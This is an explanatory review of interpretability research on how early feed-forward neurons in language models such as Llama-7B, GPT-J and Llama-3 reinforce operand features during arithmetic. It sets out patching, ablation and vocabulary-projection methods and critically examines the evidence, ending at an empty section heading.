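# Early-layer feed-forward neurons that amplify numerical features in language models

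## How feed-forward neurons process numbers, and how they are tested

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Such models can do small sums without writing out intermediate steps. Given "3+5=", a competent one puts most of its probability on "8". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who use a network's weights and internal values to work out how it produces its outputs, often study how models do this. Arithmetic suits their work because the answers are clear-cut and they can change one number without changing anything else.

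Small units called feed-forward neurons, in the model's early layers, process "3" and "5" separately before the model combines them. The model later moves information about both numbers to the "=" sign, where it produces the answer. It is fairly well established that something in these early layers matters, but researchers disagree about what the neurons there do. Some find neurons scattered over many layers that reinforce numerical information. Others find that the first layer does most of this, by completing the partial representation of each number that the model's input table provides. Still others argue that numerical information is spread over so many neurons that singling out individual ones is misleading.

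### From "3+5=" to "8"

Take Llama-7B, in which Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, traced this same sum. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, here "3", "+", "5" and "=". Each token has an entry in a table of embeddings, a vector of a few thousand numbers, and that vector starts off the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total: each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $x_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

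$$x_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + A_i^l + F_i^l$$

where $A$ is what the attention part of the layer adds and $F$ is what the feed-forward part adds. No layer overwrites anything, though a layer can cancel something by adding its negative. Llama-7B has 32 such layers, numbered 0 to 31, each with 32 attention heads and 11,008 feed-forward neurons.

Attention is the only part that moves content between positions. A head working at position $i$ gives each position $j$ a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and adds $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at $i$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's fixed matrices. All these models are decoder-only transformers, so $j \le i$. A neuron acting at "3" therefore has information only about the "3" and, usually, a marker for the start of the text, because the plus sign and the "5" come later. At "5", attention could in principle have brought in the "3" and the plus sign.

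The feed-forward layer works on each position by itself, and its output is a sum over neurons:

$$F = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

The vector $v_n$ is the neuron's output vector, which stays fixed once training ends. The number $a_n$ is its activation, which depends on the input. (Yu and Ananiadou's names for these are "fc2 vector" and "coefficient score".) A neuron can therefore only ever write one thing, more or less strongly. In the plain design, which GPT-J and Pythia use,

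$$a_n = \sigma(k_n \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the stream at that position, $k_n$ is another fixed vector, the direction that the neuron detects, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that roughly lets positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. Llama models use gated neurons, which have two detecting vectors and multiply the results:

$$a_n = \sigma(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

The sum over output vectors has the same form for plain and gated neurons, so an analysis made for plain neurons carries over to gated ones, as Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. But the factor $u_n \cdot x$ in a gated neuron can be negative, and then the neuron subtracts its output vector, which a plain neuron hardly ever does. Whether a neuron strengthens what it detects therefore depends on that sign, as well as on whether its output vector and the direction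 it detects point roughly the same way. A neuron whose two directions do is called an "enrichment neuron".

GPT-J also runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so its layer 0 neurons read only the token's embedding, and their activations on the token "3" are identical in every sentence that contains it. In Llama models, attention runs first, so the activations of layer 0 neurons could depend on the other tokens. This doesn't seem to happen for arithmetic, since Nikankin and colleagues found no head in Llama-3-8B that moves information between the operands and the operator that early.

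The last step uses only the stream at the final position, "=". An unembedding matrix $E_u$ turns it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A neuron that acts on "3" in layer 5 can therefore affect the output only if a later attention head copies its contribution to "=".

### What counts as one number

The choice of tokenizer hardly matters for "3+5=" but matters a lot for "226-68=". Llama-7B's tokenizer has number tokens only for single digits, so it splits 226 into "2", "2" and "6". GPT-J and Pythia keep numbers whole up to 520, and Llama-3 up to about 1,000. A survey of vocabularies in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists GPT-2, GPT-NeoX, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-R1 as having multi-digit tokens, and Mistral, Gemma and Qwen as using single-digit tokens. Multi-digit tokens persist in current commercial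 systems. The token counts that *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) gives for two Claude models are consistent with three digits per token.

Tokenization determines what an early neuron can detect. In Llama-3, "226" is a single token with its own embedding, so a layer-0 neuron can respond to its being over 200, even, or ending in 6 without information from any other position. Llama-7B splits the number into digits, and no layer-0 neuron can respond this way at the first "2", because the number could still be two, twenty-something, or two hundred and something. A neuron at the "6" can detect the number's size only if attention has first gathered the earlier digits.

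Nikankin and colleagues warn that their results come from models with multi-digit tokens and might differ in a model that splits numbers. Likewise, results from Llama-7B, which splits numbers into digits, may not hold for models with multi-digit tokens. In Llama-7B the token "3" also appears in 37 and 503, so a neuron that reinforces "3" may be reinforcing a digit more than a quantity. Yu and Ananiadou report the same mechanism in GPT-J, which is some reassurance. Tokenization also affects the output. After "15+37=", Llama-7B's next token is only the "5" of 52, whereas Llama-3-8B can give a three-digit sum in one token, and does so correctly about 99% of the time in the tests of *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026).

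### Reading a neuron and disturbing it

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final residual stream, but a researcher can multiply any other vector by it to see which tokens score highest. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. It can give very clear results for output vectors in late layers. For example, Yu and Ananiadou's list of top tokens for neuron 3,696 in layer 28 of Llama-7B includes "8", "eight", "VIII", "huit", "acht" and "otto".

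Vocabulary projection tends to produce meaningless tokens for vectors from early in the model. For example, the embedding of "3" projects to "rd", "rum" and "quarters". One reason may be that the model doesn't apply the unembedding directly to early information at "3". An attention head first copies it to "=", applying a linear map $W_O W_V$, called the value-output transformation. Because the map is linear, researchers can apply it to a single vector before projection. With the layer 15 matrices, the embedding of "3" then gives "three", "Three", "RGB" and "triple". Yu and Ananiadou call a neuron "hidden-interpretable" if its output vector favours meaningful tokens only after this transformation. They acknowledge that the theory behind vocabulary projection is incomplete, so they support it with interventions.

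The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation, which Yu and Ananiadou use, sets the contribution to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever is specific to the current sum and keeps what all the sums have in common. The component's contribution may never be zero in normal use, so the two methods can give different results for the same neuron.

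Ablation also works in reverse. Nikankin and colleagues mean-ablate everything *outside* a chosen set of components and ask how much of the model's performance is left, a quantity they call faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, $c$ is the chosen set, $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the set does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

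Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one it had on a different prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on one sum, saves the layer-0 feed-forward module's output at the first operand, and pastes it in while the model runs on a second sum. Every later layer computes from the altered stream, and the change in the final probabilities shows how much the component mattered. The method is also called causal mediation analysis, as *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) explains, and the change that runs through the component is its indirect effect.

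All of this takes at least one run of the model per component. Yu and Ananiadou could afford it for attention heads, with 1,024 separate interventions on a set of 1,600 prompts. Llama-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons. Attribution avoids the expense by estimating each neuron's contribution with a formula or a gradient. Theirs compares the log probability of the final token $w$ with and without the neuron's term added to the stream at the last position:

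$$\log p(w \mid x + A + a_n v_n) - \log p(w \mid x + A)$$

The formula skips all later layers and applies the unembedding directly. This is tolerable for a late neuron at "=", but the formula doesn't directly apply to a neuron at "3", whose influence is entirely indirect. Claims about early neurons therefore need another step.

### Patching every module at every position

All the views start from a finding in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023). Stolfo and colleagues patched each attention module and each feed-forward module at each position of an arithmetic question. Their main model was GPT-J (6B), and they repeated the experiments on Pythia 2.8B, Llama-7B and Goat, a version of Llama fine-tuned for arithmetic. The questions had six phrasings, from "How much is 11 plus 7?" to the bare formula, and each question followed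 two worked examples. Operands were normally between 1 and 300. For each phrasing and each of the four basic operations, they drew 50 pairs of questions for GPT-J, which answers about two thirds of them correctly. They allowed only single-digit results for Llama because its tokenizer splits numbers.

The two questions in a pair share an operation and differ in their operands. Call the result of one question $r$ and that of the other $r'$. Stolfo and colleagues saved a module's output on the question with result $r$, pasted it into the run on the question with result $r'$, and measured how far the probabilities moved towards $r$:

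$$IE(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*_z(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*_z(r')}{P^*_z(r')}\right]$$

$P$ is the probability without the patch and $P^*_z$ the probability with module output $z$ patched. In an invented example, a patch raises $r$ from 1% to 5% and lowers $r'$ from 60% to 30%. The terms are 4 and 1, and the indirect effect is 2.5. Because the changes are relative, a small gain in the probability of an unlikely number can add a lot to the indirect effect. Stolfo and colleagues checked whether this affected their results by repeating the measurement with differences of log probabilities, and the same places stood out.

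There were four of them in GPT-J:

- the first feed-forward layer at the first operand;
- the first feed-forward layer at the second operand;
- the attention modules of layers 11 to 18 at the last token;
- the feed-forward layers around layer 20, also at the last token.

When they held the operands fixed and changed the operation instead, the pattern was much the same, except that the early effect appeared at the words for the operation. Their explanation is that early layers process the numbers at their positions in the question, attention carries the output to the end of the question, and late feed-forward layers turn it into the answer.

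If that account is right, a module that carries the operands should matter whenever the operands change, while a module that carries the result should matter only when the result changes. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with pairs of problems that had different operands but the same result, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. The first feed-forward layer still had a high effect at the operands, and attention kept its effect at the last token, but the late feed-forward layers lost most of theirs.

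To measure the drop, they summed the effect, as $\log(IE+1)$, over all feed-forward modules and positions, then computed the share of that total that came from the second half of the layers at the last token. In GPT-J this share was 40.2% when the result changed and 4.4% when it stayed the same. It also fell in the other models, from 33.5% to 7.4% in Goat, from 36.1% to 7.5% in Llama-7B, and from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B. When the numbers in GPT-J's questions were written as words, the share fell from 27.8% to 4.5%.

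This is good evidence about the late layers, but it is weaker than it looks for the early ones. When $r = r'$, the formula for the indirect effect reduces to $(P^* - P)^2 / (2PP^*)$, which is positive whether the patch raises or lowers the answer's probability. The experiment also patches only one position at a time. If the first layer's output for "25" replaces its output for "14" in "14 plus 18", the residual stream at that position combines the embedding of 14 with the layer output for 25, while the other operand is still 18. This combination doesn't favor 32, so 32 loses probability. In the original experiment, a patch at one operand likewise leads to neither $r$ nor $r'$, so the high score probably comes more from the old answer losing probability than from the new one gaining it.

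Stolfo and colleagues expect the first feed-forward layer to have a high effect at tokens that vary, since it probably affects how the model represents those tokens. This caveat deserves more weight than it usually gets. Any module that reads a token directly gives a different output when the token changes, and swapping in the output for another token is bound to disrupt later computation, whether the module was amplifying the number, completing its embedding or doing something else.

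Their further experiments support this. Untuned Pythia 2.8B answers only 0.9% of three-operand questions correctly, but it still shows the early effect at the operands. After fine-tuning, accuracy rises to about 40% and the late site appears.

Comparisons with other tasks support the same conclusion. In a retrieval task, the prompt told GPT-J how many of each of two things Paul has and asked for one of the numbers. In a factual task, GPT-J completed statements about subjects such as capitals and birthplaces. The late feed-forward layers at the last token accounted for only 8.7% of the effect in retrieval and 4.2% in the factual task, against 40.2% in arithmetic, so their large role in arithmetic looks specific to computing a result. The early site does not look specific in this way. In the factual task, the main effect was in early feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens, and in retrieval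 there was a strong effect at the name of the item in question. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests a task without arithmetic, in which the prompt pairs entities with attributes and then asks for one entity's attribute. Patching after a swap of the attributes produced a large effect in layer 0 at the attributes' positions, although that measurement combines attention and feed-forward output.

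Stolfo and colleagues also compared single "neurons" in layer 19, by which they mean coordinates of the layer's output, not the neurons defined above. The 400 most influential coordinates for sums written in digits overlapped by 50% with the 400 for sums written in words. The overlap was 22 to 23% between sums and number retrieval, and 9 to 10%, the level expected by chance, between sums and facts. They did not run this comparison for the first layer, where it would have helped most with the present question.

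### Later checks on where the operands go

Later experiments support this broad route. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the patching in Llama-3-8B without worked examples in the prompt, using only sums that the model gets right. They also found that the first feed-forward layer matters at the operands and the operator, and that the middle and late layers matter at the end. They report similar results for Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama-3-8B, they identified the heads that move the information. One head in layer 16 copies from the first operand, one in layer 15 from the second, and one in layer 2 from the operator. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) likewise traces the arrival of operand information to particular attention modules in Llama-3 and OLMo 2.

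In one test, Nikankin and colleagues cut off all earlier attention into the positions from which these heads copy, and the circuit worked as well as before. The heads therefore need to carry information about only one token from each position to "=". In "3+5=", the information copied from "5", including anything early neurons add there, does not need to depend on the "3".

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, reached a similar conclusion using a refined kind of mean ablation. For every token in a sum, they replaced the residual stream after the first several layers with its average over many other sums that have the *same* token in the same place. The average keeps what the early layers compute from a number alone and removes information specific to the other numbers. In Llama-3-8B, on sums of three numbers, performance stayed high when they did this for the first 15 layers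 and collapsed at 16. After that, the last token needed access to the other tokens in only two layers, 15 and 16, which contain the two operand-copying heads. With these restrictions, the model solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model gets right, compared with 85% for two-number addition and 71% for multiplication. In Pythia and GPT-J, the early stage in which tokens don't need information from each other can be shorter.

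This does not show that the early layers are idle. Mamidanna and colleagues' average preserves the processing discussed here, and they mention the "understanding" of a number token as something these layers may be doing. When they copied the raw embeddings straight past the early layers, performance collapsed. They suspect that this shortcut gives the later layers vectors unlike any they normally receive, so the failure alone does not prove that the early layers extract numerical features, though it is consistent with early neurons that process each number separately.

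*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports a result that appears to conflict with the claim that operands need no contact in early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the attention of layer 0 made 95.7% of the answers wrong, and ablating that of layer 1 made 42.2% wrong. But early attention probably does more than carry operands between positions. Mamidanna and colleagues found that merely cutting off attention to the start-of-text marker severely harms performance. Ablating a whole attention module removes that attention too, along with anything the module adds to every token alike, so the damage doesn't prove that the numbers exchange information in early layers.

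In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026; workshop version 2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann studied the same flow mainly by reading the residual stream. They took prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" and applied vocabulary projection to the stream at the last token, after both the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer. Their main model, GPT-NeoX-20B, solves 97% of their additions with numbers below 100 and 79% of those with larger numbers.

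Much of what Baeumel and colleagues found confirms the earlier account. The first operand was the top token after attention in at least one layer in 49% of the prompts, and the second in 45%. Neither was the top token after any feed-forward layer. The correct sum emerged from about layer 26 of 44 for small numbers and around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones. Swapping attention outputs between prompts showed that the inputs arrive in layers 12 to 19. GPT-2 XL, which fails nearly all of these sums, shows no comparable division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers. The researchers think this division is crucial for getting sums right, and it may be, but the two models also differ in size and training.

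Baeumel and colleagues' claim that GPT-NeoX-20B recognises the task early has weaker support. They base it on number tokens gaining a much larger share of the probability after the feed-forward part from about layer 9 on. GPT-2 XL favours number tokens from the first layer, but they sensibly don't interpret this as understanding, because no context can have reached the last token by then. Context can have reached it by layer 9, so GPT-NeoX-20B may recognise the task there, but a preference for number tokens is weak evidence that it does. The claim also covers only the last token, as the study did not examine what feed-forward neurons do at the operand positions.

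In 64% of cases, when one operand appeared as a top token, the other did not. GPT-NeoX-20B cannot add 306 and 136 without both, so the missing operand must be present in some form that vocabulary projection does not pick up. Baeumel and colleagues conjecture that the model treats one number as an explicit argument and gradually transforms the other into the result. Alternatively, the projection may simply miss the operand. Operands became readable around layer 21 on average, somewhat after the layers where swapping them already changed the answer. Early output vectors at "3" and "5" are even further from the unembedding, so an unreadable projection there is poor evidence that a neuron has nothing to do with numbers.

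## The view that scattered early neurons reinforce the operands

Yu and Ananiadou have made the most detailed case that many early neurons process numbers even though their vocabulary projections look meaningless. They argue that neurons scattered over the first half of Llama-7B amplify numerical features already present in the embeddings of the operands "3" and "5".

They divide the path from "3+5=" to "8" into four stages:

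1. In feature enhancing, early feed-forward neurons at "3" and "5" reinforce the features "three" and "five".
2. In feature transferring, attention copies the embeddings and the neurons' additions to "=", which also puts them into a form that vocabulary projection can pick up.
3. In feature predicting, an attention head in layer 17 uses these features to activate deep neurons that favour "8".
4. In prediction enhancing, the lower deep neurons help to activate the higher ones, and together they raise the probability of "8".

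Yu and Ananiadou worked out these stages roughly backwards, from the answer to the operands, so the case for the early neurons depends partly on what they found in the later layers.

### The head and the neurons behind "8"

They first zeroed one attention head at a time. The intact model answered 74.8% of their two-digit problems correctly, and zeroing any one of 976 of the 1,024 heads changed accuracy by 2% or less. Head 22 of layer 17 had the largest effect. Without it, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 42.9% on addition and from 94.4% to 72.3% on subtraction, but only from 51.4% to 48.2% on division. Division depended on head 19 of layer 14, whose removal lowered accuracy to 13.8%.

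Removing head 22 does similar damage to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit sums, and to steps with and without a carry. Yu and Ananiadou take this as evidence that the head stores memorised one-digit facts such as 3+5=8, but the same pattern would appear if the head only moved operand information to "=". The experiment is good evidence that the head matters for addition and subtraction, but much weaker evidence about what it stores.

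To find out which neurons the head acts through, they introduced comparative neuron analysis. The method compares the same neuron under two conditions, which can be two prompts given to one model or one prompt given to an intact and an altered model. Here they ran "3+5=" through Llama-7B with and without head 22. Let $I_n$ be neuron $n$'s importance score, the amount by which its term raises the log probability of "8" at the last position. They then ranked the neurons by

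$$\Delta_n = I_n^{\text{intact}} - I_n^{\text{ablated}}$$

A neuron ranks high if it contributes a lot to "8" in the intact model and loses most of that contribution when the head is missing.

The score comes from their earlier work on factual questions, *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023), which uses a four-token vocabulary to explain why a simpler score is inadequate. If the logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first token has a probability of 3%. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises that probability to 20%. Adding 6 to the first and 4 to each of the others has the same effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling the original contribution to 6, 2, 2 and 2 raises the probability to 64%. A neuron's effect thus depends on its output vector, its activation and what the stream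 already contains, and a good score has to account for all three.

They chose log probability over plain probability because it starts to rise earlier in the model. Plain probability rises mostly near the end, so a score based on it picks out neurons in layers 23 to 31 of Llama-7B, while a score based on log probability picks out neurons in layers 17 to 31.

They also compared the log-probability score with seven alternatives on 3,141 questions for which Llama-7B ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens. For each question and method, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons. The average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2% with the log-probability score and to 10.0% with the best alternative. It rose slightly, to 22.9%, when they chose neurons by activation alone.

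The score is less good at dividing credit among neurons. On questions with numerical answers, the positive scores of Llama-7B's feed-forward neurons summed to 71.6, but negative scores cancelled most of this, leaving a total of 6.5. The top 100 neurons' scores summed to 6.6. Many other subsets would give a similar sum, so this doesn't show that those 100 neurons account for the whole effect of the feed-forward layers.

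For "3+5=", the comparison with and without head 22 led to these three neurons:

| Neuron | Some of its top tokens | Importance, intact → head ablated | Activation, intact → head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28, neuron 3,696 | 8, eight, VIII, huit | 0.82 → 0.13 | 6.21 → 0.95 |
| Layer 25, neuron 7,164 | six, eight, Four, twelve | 0.31 → 0.07 | 8.44 → 2.08 |
| Layer 19, neuron 5,769 | eight, VIII, 8, III | 0.20 → 0.06 | 3.79 → 1.28 |

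If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.82 means that neuron 3,696 multiplies the probability of "8" by about 2.3 at that point in the model. Without the head, the factor is only 1.1. Yu and Ananiadou treat all three as neurons for "eight", though the tokens of neuron 7,164 look more like a list of even numbers.

Yu and Ananiadou tested these deep neurons on every one-digit addition and subtraction. Zeroing the 99 most important ones for each problem made Llama-7B lose all its correct answers. When they kept those 99 and zeroed all the other feed-forward neurons in layers 17 to 31, about 165,000 of them, the model lost only 3.9% of its correct answers. Keeping ten neurons per problem was enough to preserve most answers.

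The three neurons in the table also form a chain. The output vector of neuron 5,769 has a large inner product with the directions that the other two detect, so activating it helps to activate them. Neuron 7,164 does the same for neuron 3,696. In the wider set of sums, zeroing the lowest of the 99 neurons reduced the activations of the important neurons by 15.8%, a fair amount for a single neuron, though most of the activation comes from elsewhere. Neuron 5,769 is at the bottom of the chain for "3+5=", and Yu and Ananiadou used it as the target when they searched the early layers.

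### Tracing neuron 5,769 back to "3" and "5"

A neuron at "3" does not directly add anything to the stream at "=", so the log-probability score cannot be used to find it. Yu and Ananiadou had the same problem with factual questions, where they distinguished "value neurons", which directly raise the probability of the answer, from "query neurons", which help activate the value neurons. They found query neurons by taking inner products with the directions that value neurons detect. Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers for each question cut the probability of the right answer in Llama-7B by 95%, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons.

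These neurons evidently mattered, but most were uninterpretable when projected onto the vocabulary. Yu and Ananiadou left this problem for future work in the earlier paper, then introduced the hidden-interpretable neuron to address it.

In the arithmetic study, they scored each early neuron by what its contribution would look like after attention had copied it:

$$s_n = k \cdot (W_O W_V\, a_n v_n)$$

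Here $a_n v_n$ is what neuron $n$ adds at "3" or "5", $W_O W_V$ is the value-output transformation, and $k$ is the direction that neuron 5,769 detects. A high score means that neuron $n$'s contribution, once copied to "=", would help activate neuron 5,769. The formula simplifies Llama-7B, whose gated neurons each have two detecting vectors. Yu and Ananiadou describe only one and do not say which one they used.

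The neurons with the highest scores had output vectors that became readable after the transformation. Here are their two examples, next to the embeddings of the operands:

| Vector | Some top tokens before the transformation | Some top tokens after layer 15's transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, neuron 4,072 | rd, quarters, PO, Constraint | III, three, Three, 3, triple |
| Embedding of "3" | rd, rum, quarters, Af | three, Three, RGB, triple, 3 |
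| Layer 11, neuron 2,258 | enz, Trace, lis, vid | XV, fifth, Fif, Five, five |
| Embedding of "5" | th, esa, gi, AXI | Fif, XV, fif, fifth |

I find it striking

 that this search led to the operands at all. Its target favours "eight", and nothing in the formula rewards an early neuron for having anything to do with "three" or "five". This is what one would expect if neuron 5,769 responds to the operands' features. There is a duller explanation, which is that number words resemble one another inside the model, so a neuron for "eight" responds a little to any number. Two examples from one sum can't rule that out.

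Some of the tokens that appear before the transformation are also likely continuations of the operand. "rd" follows "3" in "3rd", "th" follows "5" in "5th", and "quarters" often follows "three". The unembedding matrix is used to predict the next token, so it makes sense that applying it to an operand's embedding produces likely continuations. Neuron 4,072 shares both "rd" and "quarters" with the embedding of "3", which suggests that its output vector points partly in the same direction as the embedding. Neuron 2,258 shares tokens with the embedding of "5" only after the transformation.

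The reinforcement itself is simple, because the transformation is linear:

$$W_O W_V (x + a_n v_n) = W_O W_V\, x + a_n\, W_O W_V\, v_n$$

If $x$ is the embedding of "3" and $v_n$ is the output vector of neuron 4,072, both terms on the right favour "three", so the neuron strengthens what attention copies when its activation is positive. The model may repeat information it already has because of layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part of a layer. After rescaling, the operand's share of the stream matters more than its absolute size, and that share would shrink as other neurons add their vectors unless something kept reinforcing it. This explanation is a conjecture that Yu and Ananiadou did not test, and their equations leave out layer normalisation.

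Results from other models fit the transferring stage reasonably well. Baeumel and colleagues found that number tokens held around 87% to 99% of the probability, on average, right after attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21. This is consistent with attention delivering numerical content in a readable form, although the high probabilities may partly reflect the model just predicting that some number comes next.

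The separate predicting stage in layer 17 may be specific to Llama-7B. In Llama-3-8B, Mamidanna and colleagues traced the transfer of operands to layers 15 and 16. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* zeroed all attention output from a given layer to the end. Accuracy on three-digit addition collapsed when the zeroing started at layer 16 or earlier but was essentially unchanged when it started at layer 17 or later, so attention in that model finishes its part in the sum by layer 16.

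### Choosing neurons by their weights alone

To show that neurons like 4,072 matter in general, Yu and Ananiadou needed a way to pick them out without tracing each sum. They went through all 176,128 feed-forward neurons in layers 0 to 15 and did the following:

1. They applied the value-output transformations of attention layers 0 to 16 to the neuron's output vector.
2. They projected the results into the vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens.
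3. They kept the neuron if $M$ or more of those tokens had to do with numbers or operations.

They then zeroed all the selected neurons at once and gave Llama-7B the one-digit additions and subtractions again. They repeated this with one-digit divisions such as "72/8=". The table shows what percentage of its correct answers the model lost.

| Threshold $M$ | Neurons zeroed | Loss on addition and subtraction | Loss on division |
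|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51,980 | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 10,426 | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| 2 | 1,953 | 53.9% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 510 | 43.4% | 25.7% |

Zeroing 1,953 random neurons from the same layers reduced performance on addition and subtraction by only 2.6%. For division, zeroing 10,426 random neurons reduced performance by 5.1%.

This is the best evidence for their view. With $M=2$, the filter selects about 1% of the early neurons, and removing them makes the model lose more than half of its correct answers. With $M=3$, it selects 0.3%, and the loss is still 43.4%. The filter uses only the model's weights, not sums, activations or effects on accuracy, so Yu and Ananiadou cannot have selected these neurons because they happened to matter. The evidence for the deep neurons lacks this advantage, because the method chose them separately for each sum with the answer known.

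The random control does not show whether the selected neurons matter because of their numerical content or because they are more influential in general. Some of them may also have passed the filter by chance. The filter accepts words for operations as well as numbers, and zeroing a neuron removes it at every position, so part of the damage may come from changes at "+" or "=" rather than any effect on the operands.

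The result also supports the word "scattered" less than it seems to. Yu and Ananiadou do not break the selected neurons down by layer. Layer 0 has 11,008 neurons, so it could in principle contain all 1,953, or even the 10,426. Neurons 4,072 and 2,258 show that hidden-interpretable neurons exist as high as layers 11 and 12, but the ablation does not show whether the damage is spread over sixteen layers or concentrated in the first. Repeating the ablation one layer at a time would show this.

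They argue for a wide distribution because the model relies almost entirely on a few deep neurons, while zeroing 10,426 early ones still leaves about a third of the answers intact. The comparison is a little unfair, because they picked the 99 deep neurons separately for each sum, whereas the early set has to serve all sums. Their earlier work on factual questions has a fairer comparison. They took the 300 highest-ranked neurons for each question with a numerical answer and counted how many recurred in more than half of the questions. In Llama-7B, 84 value neurons did, but only 39 query neurons, which help to activate other neurons. Query neurons therefore seem to vary more from question to question, at least for facts.

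A fine-tuning experiment gives some indirect support. Yu and Ananiadou trained 32 copies of Llama-7B on two-digit arithmetic using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, here in one attention layer per copy. The original model scored 63% on this test, which included negative results such as 3-5=-2. Copies with the matrices in one of layers 1 to 9 reached about 90%. From layer 10 on, accuracy fell as the matrices were placed in later layers, at a different rate in layers 10 to 16 than in layers 17 to 30.

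The deep neurons changed in the same way. On average, the activations of the 50 most important ones rose by 42% when the matrices were in layers 1 to 9, by 29% in layers 10 to 16, and by just 2% in layers 17 to 30. This fits the view that early layers prepare the operands and deep neurons use the result. But a change made early in a model can affect more layers, so accuracy would probably decline like this under other accounts too.

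### Division and GPT-J

The early neurons tested on division are the same ones tested on addition and subtraction, because the filter that selects them doesn't depend on the operation. Yu and Ananiadou first used these neurons to explain addition and subtraction, but they also matter for division. This is expected if they reinforce operands, since an operand is the same number whatever the model does with it. However, disabling the smaller sets harms division less than addition and subtraction, while disabling 10,426 neurons harms it more.

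Division fits the rest of the account less well. Zeroing the 99 most important deep neurons eliminated 84.6% of the correct answers, but keeping only those 99 in the deep layers still eliminated 48.7%, compared with 3.9% in the equivalent test for addition and subtraction. So division needs many deep neurons that the method doesn't find. The chain among the ones it does find is also weak, since zeroing the lowest of the 99 reduced the activations by only 1.3%.

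Yu and Ananiadou also repeated the analysis in GPT-J, using two-digit subtraction. No single head matters much for addition in that model. Removing the most important of the five heads they list lowers accuracy only from 97% to 94%, which leaves little difference for comparative neuron analysis to examine. Subtraction accuracy, however, falls from 78.6% to 41.8% without head 9 of layer 13. When they applied the filter to GPT-J's early neurons, zeroing 4,272 of them eliminated all the correct answers, zeroing 1,228 eliminated 83.4% of them, and zeroing 564 eliminated 20.8%.

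GPT-J keeps two-digit numbers whole, so the finding doesn't depend on a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits. But Yu and Ananiadou report no random control for GPT-J, which makes the 100% hard to interpret, since zeroing any 4,000 neurons might do considerable harm in a different model. The deep neurons are also less decisive in GPT-J than in Llama-7B. GPT-J lost 58.4% of its correct answers when the top 99 were zeroed, and 37.5% when only those were kept.

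### What the percentages mean, and what the filter did

Yu and Ananiadou report decreases in accuracy as shares of the original accuracy, not as percentage points, though they don't specify this. For example, zeroing head 22 reduced accuracy on one-digit addition from 88.9% to 47.6%. They report this fall of 41.3 points as 46.5%, which is 41.3 divided by 88.9. The figures for early neurons must also be shares. Llama-7B solves only 88.9% of the one-digit additions and 82.0% of the subtractions to begin with, so it can't lose 98.7 points. A loss of 53.9% therefore leaves it solving roughly 40% of the problems.

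The percentages also show that the tests were small. Yu and Ananiadou do not state the number of problems behind these ablations, but the addition and subtraction figures are all consistent with a set of 76 that the intact model gets right. If so, zeroing the 1,953 selected neurons lost 41 answers, and zeroing 1,953 random ones lost 2. That gap is too large to be an accident of the sample size, even though they report only one random set. Smaller differences are less reliable. The division figures fit 39 problems, so zeroing 1,953 neurons would have lost 12 answers and zeroing 510 would have lost 10. The GPT-J figures fit 24 problems, so the 20.8% would be 5 answers.

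How they combined the 17 attention layers is unclear. They may have required $M$ matches in the top 50 tokens from at least one layer, or counted matches across all 17 lists, up to 850 tokens per neuron. They could also have added the 17 transformed vectors and projected the sum once. These rules would select different neurons, and a neuron with more lists is more likely to be selected by chance.

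Attention in layers 0 to 12 has already run by the time neuron 4,072 of layer 12 acts, so only attention from layer 13 on can copy the neuron's contribution. Taken literally, the filter also tests the neuron with transformations from layers 0 to 12, which the model never applies to it. Yu and Ananiadou may have used only the layers above each neuron, but they don't state this limit when they describe the filter.

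The row for $M=0$ doesn't match the stated rule either. Every list of tokens contains zero or more number words, so a threshold of zero should admit all 176,128 neurons, but the table has 51,980. Yu and Ananiadou most likely required more than $M$ matches. In that case, the 51,980 neurons have at least one match, and the 1,953 have at least three, rather than the two that the description implies. They may instead have narrowed the neurons down in an earlier step that they don't mention. The ablation results stand in either case, but anyone who followed the description exactly would get different sets of neurons. A replication could start from their published code.

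### Tests on newer models

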